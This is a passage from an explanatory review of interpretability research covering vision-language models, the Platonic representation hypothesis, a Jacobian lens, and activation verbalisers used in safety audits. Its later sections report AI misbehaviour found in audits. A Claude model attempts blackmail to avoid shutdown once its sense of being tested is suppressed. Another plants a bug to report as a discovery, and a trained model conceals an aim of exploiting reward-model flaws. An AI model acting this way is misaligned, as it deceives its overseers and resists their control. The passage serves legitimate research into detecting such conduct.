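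To find where a model stores information about an object, Neo and colleagues removed the visual tokens on the object and its immediate neighbours, about 33 on average. The model then identified the object much less often than when they removed 40 tokens chosen at random or by a standard attribution method. Information about an object is therefore mostly in the tokens at the object's position. Other tokens can hold information about the whole picture. They also found counts of objects in background tokens, and Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found in *What's in the Image?* that the tokens of the request, such as "describe the image", come to store information about the entire picture.

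The readings were much less clear in Qwen2-VL-2B, where only 6.5 percent of visual tokens decoded to the correct object class in the best layer. Two papers suggest that the logit lens may be the problem. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that visual tokens in layers 26 to 28 of a VLM decoded mostly to commas, articles and prepositions. After the researchers removed a direction that text has in common, the same tokens decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". *LatentLens* (2026) compares each visual token with the activations that a language model produces for words in full sentences. With this method, visual tokens were readable in all layers. A patch of a church tower matched "large tower with clocks", while the logit lens gave fragments of words. On another patch, LatentLens gave "couch" and the logit lens gave "potato", presumably because the logit lens is suited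 to reading out the next word.

The layer matters because models add facts about a subject in their early MLP layers. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues report in *Too Late to Recall* that many VLMs recall facts about a pictured subject worse than the language models they are built on do from text. They describe this as a two-hop problem, in which the model has to represent who or what is in the picture and then recall facts about it. If the first hop finishes only in the middle layers, the early layers that would have supplied the facts have already run. LatentLens makes this timing less certain, since a description like "large tower with clocks" is readable early. But to recall who built the tower, the model has to know which tower it is, and that description is too general to identify it.

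### Wrong answers despite good visual information

Fu and colleagues compared VLMs with their own image encoders on tasks that need no outside knowledge. In one, a dot labelled REF marks a point on an object, and the model has to choose the corresponding point among four in another picture. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its vectors for the marked patches and took the most similar one. They also gave the VLM a blank picture with the same question. These are the results for DINOv2 joined to the language model Vicuna, in percent:

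| Task | Encoder alone | VLM | VLM with a blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same part on two different objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Same point in two views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Same art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Odd one out among 3D objects | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

Giving this VLM the picture hardly improved its performance. It chose each answer letter about as often as it did with a blank picture, so its choices mostly reflected the language model's biases. Three widely used VLMs of the time, Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, also did worse than their vision encoders.

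Fu and colleagues then looked for where the failure occurs. Comparing patches still worked on activations from the projector and most of the language model's layers, so the information was still there. Adding trainable vectors to the prompt helped only slightly. Fine-tuning the language model generally helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector, which suggests that the main problem is how the language model uses the information it receives.

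The language model can also make up for an encoder's weaknesses, as Takishita, Gala and colleagues concluded in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* after disabling parts of the attention in three CLIP-based VLMs. Encoders also differ in the information they hold. *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models* (2024) found that DINOv2 represents depth and surface orientation, while CLIP does so poorly. But the two encoders were only 3.5 points apart on Fu and colleagues' easier test of judging which of two objects is closer.

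Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, tested newer models and proposed a reason for the gap. They think VLMs turn the contents of images into names and then compare the names. When Qwen3-VL-8B could reason in writing, it matched 65.3 percent of points with familiar names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and 47.9 percent of points without them, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. Comparing its activations directly gave 68.6 and 61.6 percent. With invented squiggles, written reasoning lowered the model's score from 57.1 to 37.7 percent, because it described the shapes inaccurately and then relied on the descriptions. Teaching models arbitrary names for the squiggles improved their scores. Training them directly on the matching task improved scores even more, without making the shapes more readable as words, so names are only one way to solve the task.

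Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, objects that these comparisons favor the probe, because the researcher tells it which patches to compare while the model has to find the marked points itself. Comparing the patches is also trivial when the correct squiggle is an exact copy of the reference. Zhang therefore also trained a probe on the activations at the position where the model answers, which contain only what the model has gathered by then. On squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41 percent correctly, this probe reached 64 percent, and the comparison of marked patches reached 100 percent. The gap between this probe and the model's answers differed by only 1.8 points between squiggles and shapes with names. Names help both the probe and the model, but in this test they don't explain why the model fails to use what the probe can read.

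Zhang found that the model fails at two different points. With exact copies, the model compares the shapes and the result reaches the answer position, but the output doesn't use it. Removing the directions the probe reads, or amplifying the activations along them up to fourfold, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. With matching parts of different real objects, the probe at the answer position did no better than the model, at about 43 percent, but comparing the marked patches was 16 points more accurate. In this case, the information is in the visual tokens but never reaches the answer position.

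The comparison between pictures relies on a small set of attention heads, 32 in Qwen3-VL-8B, that let tokens of one picture attend to tokens of the other. Blocking this attention lowered accuracy on squiggles by 15 points, more than blocking random heads in the same layers. Training only the queries and keys of these heads, about 0.02 percent of the model's parameters, raised accuracy on real objects by 25 to 28 points in the two models Zhang repaired. This is better evidence than a successful probe, because Zhang located a fault and then fixed it there. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint and covers one kind of task.

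Veikherman and colleagues estimated how common such failures are in ordinary questions about an object's colour, material or shape. A probe looked for evidence of the correct answer in the visual tokens of questions that the model had got wrong. It found such evidence for 84.4 percent of the errors of LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0 percent of those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A probe can be mistaken, so they also derived a lower bound on the true share $\mu$:

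$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{no evidence found})}{P(\text{no evidence found after blurring})}$$

For LLaVA the numerator is 15.6 percent. If the probe found no evidence in 69 percent of cases after the researchers blurred or covered the object, the bound would be about 77 percent, close to the 77.5 they report. For Qwen the bound is 61.0 percent. The bound assumes that the probe finds no evidence at least as often when evidence really is missing as when the object is blurred or covered. Human annotators also gave the probe the object's position, so Zhang's objection about marked locations applies here too, and some of these errors may come from looking in the wrong place.

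Still, directing the model's attention to the object corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it hadn't. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, similarly improved the accuracy of LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models by masking the picture to highlight regions that the deeper layers attend to. So there is good evidence that open VLMs often fail to use visual information they have. For most tasks, researchers don't know how much of a given failure is due to poor searching, poor comparison or a poor final step.

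### Do vision and language models grow alike?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared representation of reality, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things people perceive are shadows of ideal forms. On this view, pictures and texts both reflect the same underlying world, and larger models come closer to representing that world.

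Two models have different dimensions, so researchers can't compare their vectors directly. They can compare which items each model treats as similar. Take 1,024 pictures with captions. For picture $i$, find the $k$ nearest pictures according to a vision model, and for its caption, find the $k$ nearest captions according to a language model. The score is the share of items on both lists:

$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}^{\text{picture}}_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}^{\text{caption}}_k(i)|}{k}$$

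This *mutual nearest-neighbour* score, averaged over all items, is 1 if the models agree completely and about $k/n$ if they are unrelated, where $n$ is the number of items. Huh and colleagues used $k = 10$ and found that better language models had higher scores with vision models. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports the idea with a broad set of models, and reports that the agreement reflects fine distinctions that people also make.

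Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with more data. With 1,024 items, the score for one pair of models was 0.135, so the lists shared between one and two of their ten items. With 15 million items, it fell to 0.008. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have only a few other cars for neighbours, and both models will find them. In a large one, the vision model finds cars in the same pose and the language model finds captions about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the metric can detect close agreement.

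When Koepke and colleagues set $k$ to 1 percent of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore agree on broad categories but disagree on the order of items within them. Longer captions brought the models closer, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. The trend with capability also did not continue for recent language models when the researchers measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

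That last result seems to depend on the captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models, including recent ones. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the correlation between a model's exam score and its agreement with a vision model was 0.46. With careful descriptions by people it was 0.66, and still 0.59 when the researchers cut these descriptions to a tenth of their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with mathematics scores. The better captions restore the trend for newer models, but only for broad agreement, because the comparison again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items. With good captions, agreement between separately trained vision and language models was above 0.3, which is higher than between CLIP's two encoders but far below the roughly 0.5 between two models of the same kind.

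Researchers also disagree about which kinds of similarity remain in a fair comparison. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that deeper or wider networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. They corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling how the items were paired and measuring how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, measured overall structure differently, using the links that connect all the items into one network, and found convergence there too. Both teams agree that the actual distances between items are much less similar across models.

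There may be a theoretical reason to expect more agreement between models. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) presents a proof that, for one family of training methods, models of different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation if their training pairs relate the same states of one world. Ordinary language models don't meet the conditions, because they learn by predicting the next token. The researchers' 109-million-parameter text encoder agreed with vision models better than language models 660 times its size did. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) argues that existing language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation when compared in a space based on how their outputs respond to changes.

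Even strong agreement wouldn't establish that models represent reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that two models may pick up the same accidental correlations, and asks for evidence from how a model uses its representations in tasks. A simpler explanation for the broad agreement is that people take and caption photographs of the things they write about, so the two kinds of model learn from overlapping records of the same interests.

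### How far this knowledge trails text

Research on what networks learn from pictures is older than research on language models. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus showed that early layers of an image classifier detect edges and later ones detect more complex patterns, as Barez and colleagues recount. The cat-and-car neuron comes from the same line of research. Individual image encoders are still fairly well studied, and people can check a proposed feature by looking at pictures.

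Much less is known about how models connect vision and language. The logit lens dates from 2020, and Neo and colleagues applied it to visual tokens in 2024. Researchers traced factual recall in text models in 2022, and Venhoff and colleagues studied recall from pictures about three years later. Language models had large feature dictionaries by 2023, while Pach and colleagues' VLM study appeared in 2025. As a rough measure, these gaps suggest that work on VLMs is two to four years behind, though a single study using a method doesn't bring knowledge of VLMs level with that of language models. Barez and colleagues' survey runs to well over 100 pages, but its contents list has no heading for VLMs. The closest is a section of about a page on universality and the Platonic hypothesis. The survey is about safety, so this reflects its priorities as well as the state of the research.

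The results are also less settled. Researchers still disagree about the layers at which visual tokens are readable, which affects almost every account of later processing. Most of the detailed work concerns open models that join a vision encoder to an already trained language model, and Zhang examined the comparison heads only in models with 8 billion parameters. Models trained on images and text from the start have been studied much less, and the largest of them are closed.

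Repeating the Dallas experiment with a photograph of the city's skyline in place of its name could close part of the gap. Researchers would check whether the features for Dallas and Texas become active, in which layers, and whether swapping the Texas features for California ones changes the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". If the swap worked but the model often failed to answer "Austin" without the swap, the problem would be that the model fails to recognise the city or recognises it too late, rather than a fault in the steps that follow.

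## Whether internal findings predict and explain the behaviour of deployed models

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a behaviour they had already seen and looked for its cause. A developer deciding whether to release a model faces a harder problem, because the inputs that matter most are ones nobody has tried. Someone who understands the model should be able to predict something about its behaviour on those inputs that test scores alone don't reveal. Developers now attempt this for their commercial models, partly with two recent tools that turn activations into words.

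### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present a way to read from a model's middle layers which words it is ready to produce later. They developed it at Anthropic and tested it mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer $\ell$ they compute one matrix:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

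The fraction is a Jacobian. It records how a tiny change to the residual stream at position $t$ would change the last layer's residual stream at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over positions and over 1,000 varied prompts. To read an activation $h_\ell$, the researchers multiply it by this matrix, rescale the result and apply the model's own output matrix $W_U$:

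$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the few highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activation. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction corresponding to one token.

The average matters because a change can affect a word's score for reasons specific to one prompt. In the Danube prompt, almost anything that strengthens the idea of a river might raise the score for "Black", but it wouldn't in a recipe. Averaging over 1,000 prompts mostly removes such effects, leaving a direction that makes the model more likely to write "Black" wherever the word could fit.

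The logit lens leaves out $J_\ell$, so it assumes that every layer uses the same directions as the last one. This works reasonably well in late layers but badly in early ones. The tuned lens, an older alternative, is trained to predict the model's output from each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer early instead of the steps before it.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects outside responses that Anthropic invited. In one, Nanda reports that the lens seems to work well with only ten prompts of 128 tokens. For the example model, that would take 40,960 backward passes, which is little compute compared with training a large dictionary. He also replicated the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

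The lens has directions only for single tokens, so it has none for most phrases. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of Claude's layers.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked high in the readings from the middle layers. The researchers then exchanged it for "ant". Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant". The swap is

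$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the amount of each direction in the activation even if the two directions overlap, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If $h$ contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", $h'$ contains 0.2 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and the rest of the activation is unchanged. This swap changed Claude's top answer from "8" to "6".

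On 50 prompts with an unspoken step of this kind, the swap put the matching answer first 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap therefore often fails, which a few striking cases would not show.

Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer, to check whether the direction for "spider" already contains some "8". The first swap took effect about 17 percent earlier in the model, as expected if Claude identifies the animal before working out how many legs it has. Nanda considers whether a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get Paris, without identifying France as an intermediate step. In that case, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well in the same layers. The results for Claude count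 against this, but on some prompts in Qwen he found the two swaps comparably effective, so models may sometimes answer such questions in a single step.

Other examples are harder to explain away. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The word "fight" was already in the readings at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so changing the planned rhyme also changed the word before it. When Opus 4.5 was given the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 appeared in the readings first, 42 some layers later and 49 near the end, which is the order the calculation requires.

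The researchers also inserted concepts by adding a direction, such as the one for "lightning", to Claude's activations throughout the user's message. They told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. In most trials, Claude named the inserted concept without having used the word earlier in its reply.

Much of this should follow from how the lens works, since it selects directions for their influence on what the model writes, but the part of the activation involved is surprisingly small. Gurnee and colleagues computed a direction for each concept from average activations, much like the "cat" direction, and split it into a part made of lens directions, which accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers 59 percent of the time, compared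 with 5 percent for swapping the remainder. A similar split of the unspoken steps in reasoning gave 61 percent for the lens part and 28 percent for the remainder. The figure for the remainder fell to 6 percent when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the lens directions in later layers.

### What the lens doesn't cover

Claude uses some information without passing it through these directions. In one test, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

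They also returned to the task of breaking lines at a fixed width, for which an earlier Claude model tracks the character count along a curve. When Claude simply continued such a text, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readings. When asked how long the line was, it answered "46", and numbers did appear. After they replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties, Claude answered "65", but the change had no effect on where it broke lines. The absence of numbers in the readings therefore did not mean that the model wasn't counting.

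Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a band of layers. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while scores for judging sentiment or answering multiple-choice exam questions barely changed. Performance on mathematical word problems fell much less if Claude could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read them back from its own text. Anthropic's summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" is too broad, since "higher-order" here means roughly the tasks that got worse.

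### The dispute over a "global workspace"

The paper's title comes from global workspace theory. In this theory of the brain, many specialised processes run in parallel and outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens directions play a similar role in Claude. They don't claim that Claude has the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether it has experiences.

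Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They also list differences between the brain and the model. A brain keeps information in its workspace through loops, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers once. Human working memory holds three or four items, while about 25 lens directions are active at a time in Claude. The second difference shrank when the researchers gave Claude long lists of words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words Claude had already seen appeared in the lens readings at any point. When the words were all animals, nearly all of them appeared, including ones Claude hadn't reached yet, which means that several active directions can amount to one idea.

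Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, separate three claims:

1. Some representations are available for reports and flexible reasoning.
2. These representations form one unified stream, with shared mechanisms that decide what enters and how it affects the rest of the model.
3. The stream has the structure that the theory describes, including separate modules that all receive its contents.

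Butlin and colleagues think the evidence for the first claim is strong. They see only signs of the second, because a method that selects influential directions will find them even if each works in its own way. On the third, the researchers themselves say they haven't shown separate modules. Nanda accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results and calls the comparison with a global workspace the least interesting claim in the paper.

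The difference between the first two claims matters for monitoring. If everything a model deliberates about passed through one stream, a developer could watch that stream. If the lens has only picked out a collection of useful directions, it could miss a worrying thought simply because the thought doesn't correspond to a token.

### From activations to sentences

A list of words also leaves the reader to guess how they fit together. *Activation verbalisers* are language models that take an activation as input and describe it in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, added a second model that has to undo the first one's work. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor, which sees only the text, tries to rebuild the activation:

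$$z = \mathrm{AV}(h), \qquad \hat h = \mathrm{AR}(z), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$$

The idea is the same as in a sparse autoencoder, but a paragraph of English replaces the list of active entries. Training needs no examples of correct descriptions, which Neuronpedia describes as the main difference from earlier verbalisers. Because word choices can't change by tiny amounts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning to reward text that leads to a better reconstruction. Anthropic reports that the explanations start out uninformative and improve along with the reconstruction.

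The reconstruction score provides a check that earlier verbalisers lacked, but it can't detect every invented detail. The verbaliser is a language model and can add plausible details to a paragraph. If the reconstructor has learned to ignore such details, a false one doesn't lower the score. Because the two models train together, they could also develop wordings that carry information between them but mean something else to a reader.

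Another problem is that the score weights each part of an activation by its size. In the lens results, the part along lens directions never made up more than 10 percent of the variance in Claude's activations, but it accounted for most of the effect on unspoken reasoning. A verbaliser could therefore leave that part out and lose at most a tenth of its possible score.

Researchers can test a single sentence of an explanation by deleting it and seeing whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it does, the sentence is still only a hypothesis until they change the activation accordingly and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the sentence implies.

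### What developers have found in their own models

Anthropic has used the lens on scenarios from its safety tests. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down that day. While Claude was reading the emails, before it had written anything, the readings included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional".

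The second pair of words suggests that Claude recognised a test. When it could reason in writing, it said so in 71 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in none of 180. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about 30 words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", Claude mentioned a test in 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

Testing only the unaltered model would have given a different impression, because it blackmailed no one in 180 runs. If the runs were independent, that would put the true rate below about 1.7 percent. But that figure applies only to situations that Claude recognises as tests, and the experiment was meant to cover more than those. People don't use the altered model, though, so its 7 percent rate doesn't estimate how often Claude would blackmail anyone in reality. The altered model also still refused on moral grounds in most runs.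 Removing the same number of unrelated directions would help show how much of the change came from the meaning of these particular words.

The word "fake" also turned up in other audits. An auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The readings contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud", and the model left the results out of its answer without saying why. In a third case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, decided to plant one and planned to report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared at the turning point and "fake" as it chose to add the bug. The same word therefore accompanied suspicion of a test, suspicion of a document and the model's own dishonesty, and a reader can tell which only from the surrounding text.

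Anthropic met the same difficulty with Claude Mythos Preview. The model's April 2026 system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests) describes a case in which suppressing features labelled "security risk" made the model's behaviour worse, although the label might suggest the opposite. The label alone doesn't show whether a feature that is active when an action is risky is part of planning the action or a warning that holds the model back. If it is a warning, suppressing it removes a restraint.

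In one experiment with the lens, the representation of a single concept played different roles in different layers. Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was told to name either that country or a different one. According to Dehaene and colleagues, removing the "France" direction from late layers made Claude less likely to write "France" under both instructions. Removing it from earlier layers hardly affected naming, but made Claude fail to avoid the word about five times as often, so Claude needed the representation in those layers to avoid writing "France".

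All these cases come from Anthropic staff studying Anthropic's models, and the staff chose which transcripts to publish. The examples show that the readings can be revealing, but not how often "fake" or "fraud" appears when nothing is wrong. Nanda, who wants to use the lens to audit Google's Gemini, expects many false positives. If one transcript in 10,000 involved deception, and a monitor caught every such transcript but also flagged 1 percent of the others, about 100 of every 101 flags would be false.

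### Audits in which the investigators don't know the answer

Researchers often test a tool on a model with a deliberately planted fault. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that grade its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this aim. Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on this model. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens readings when the model began its answers, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in the readings from a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word in the model with the hidden aim.

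The result is clean, but the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who didn't know would have seen them among "ai", "chat", "assistant" and many others. The researchers also tested a model that had first been trained on invented documents about cheating on programming tasks and had then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. Words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared on ordinary coding requests, but they already did so before the reinforcement learning, so they may partly reflect the content of the documents rather than what the model was going to do.

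Marks and colleagues had avoided the first problem with a blind audit. They gave their model to four teams who knew that something was wrong with it but not what. Three teams could examine the model's insides and its training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the aim.

This is some of the best evidence that access to more than a model's answers helps, but it is weak because there were only four teams. The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary conversations with the model, so their success can't be credited to interpretability alone. A better experiment would give every team the training data but only half of them the activations. It would also include some models with nothing wrong, because teams that always expect a hidden aim will eventually report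 one that doesn't exist.

### Predictions about inputs nobody has tried

When interpretability experiments test predictions, the predictions are usually about the effects of interventions. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that how strongly a concept is present in the lens directions beforehand predicts how well swapping it will work. Such predictions are useful for studying the model, but people who use Claude send it new prompts and don't edit its activations.

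Victoria Li and colleagues tested this second kind of prediction in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025). They trained hundreds of small transformers on an artificial task that several rules could solve. For example, a network judging a string of brackets could check that each one closes properly or just count whether there are equal numbers of both kinds. The rules agree on "(())" and disagree on "))((", so scores on inputs like the first can't show which rule a network follows. Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would apply to new inputs from its attention patterns on familiar ones. Networks whose attention followed the nested structure tended to check that each bracket closed properly.

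When they disabled those attention patterns, however, some networks could still apply the rule. The patterns could therefore predict how a network would generalise without being the mechanism.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Jing Huang and colleagues used a language model's activations to predict whether its answers would be correct in tasks such as recalling facts and following instructions. Some of their predictors used variables that earlier interventions had shown to cause the answer, while others used any activations that correlated with correctness. Both did well on familiar kinds of input, but the causal predictors did better when the inputs changed.

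The two results are compatible because the teams made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared many networks trained on the same task, where a by-product of training can reliably accompany a rule. Huang and colleagues followed one model as its inputs changed, and a by-product may stop accompanying the answer in new conditions. A developer with a single released model is in the same situation as Huang and colleagues. Neither team studied a model as large as current commercial ones.

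The AIMO competition should provide a harder test, since it uses models that do well on olympiad problems. Štefánik and colleagues label a correct answer as brittle if the model fails on most variants of the problem, and exclude unclear cases. They plan to use 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, for about 240 test cases. With that many cases, chance alone could move a score of 69 percent by about six points in either direction, and somewhat more because the models all answer the same problems. Entrants may use a model's internal activations or only its outputs, so the results may also show whether activations improve the predictions.

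### Uses outside safety testing

Researchers can also test an explanation of a model when it leads to a claim that they can check without the model. In January 2026 Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that builds AI for brain research, published a study of a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. They found that the model relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, and they proposed these lengths as a new type of biomarker. Studies of patients can test this proposal without relying on any theory of features, which makes this a fairer test than most. So far the companies have evaluated the finding themselves, and doctors would need much larger studies by others before relying on it.

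Goodfire also reported in February 2026 that, in its own evaluation, it had roughly halved the rate at which an open Gemma model makes things up. The researchers trained probes on the model's activations to flag doubtful claims, then used the flags as a reward in further training. The method uses information inside the model but requires little understanding of how the model produces a false claim.

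In that respect it resembles Google DeepMind's finding that a plain linear probe detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did. When people know what they are looking for and have examples of it, a probe is usually hard to outperform. The lens and the verbalisers are more likely to be useful when nobody knows what to look for. Nanda expects to use the lens to suggest explanations of odd behaviour that he might not have thought of, though he wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in a given investigation. He adds that almost no existing interpretability method meets a higher standard than that.

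### Does understanding make models safer?

Barez and colleagues ask this question at the start of their survey. They think evidence from inside a model is worth having because behavioural tests can miss a model that behaves well only while it is being tested. But they describe mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many and want developers to combine it with behavioural tests. The blackmail experiment is a good example of combining them. The lens suggested that Claude had recognised a test, and an intervention removed that recognition, but researchers had to count what Claude did next to show that the recognition had affected its behaviour.

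The opposing case is that partial understanding can be worse than none. A developer who knows that a model is opaque will limit what it may do and keep watching it, but may relax those limits after getting labels for most of its neurons, or a readable paragraph for every activation, even though the labels reveal little about how the parts behave together. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks, along with methods that fail once a model is in use and the use of resources that could have gone to other safety work.

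The danger depends on how people use a finding. If "fake" appears in a transcript, someone can read the transcript and find out what happened, and a false alarm takes some of their time, but if nothing appears, there is no transcript to check. Claude broke its lines in the right place although no numbers appeared in the readings, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that misbehaviour a model has practised enough might bypass the lens in the same way. Before citing a clean reading as evidence of safety, a developer would have to show how often the method misses faults that the auditors didn't know about.
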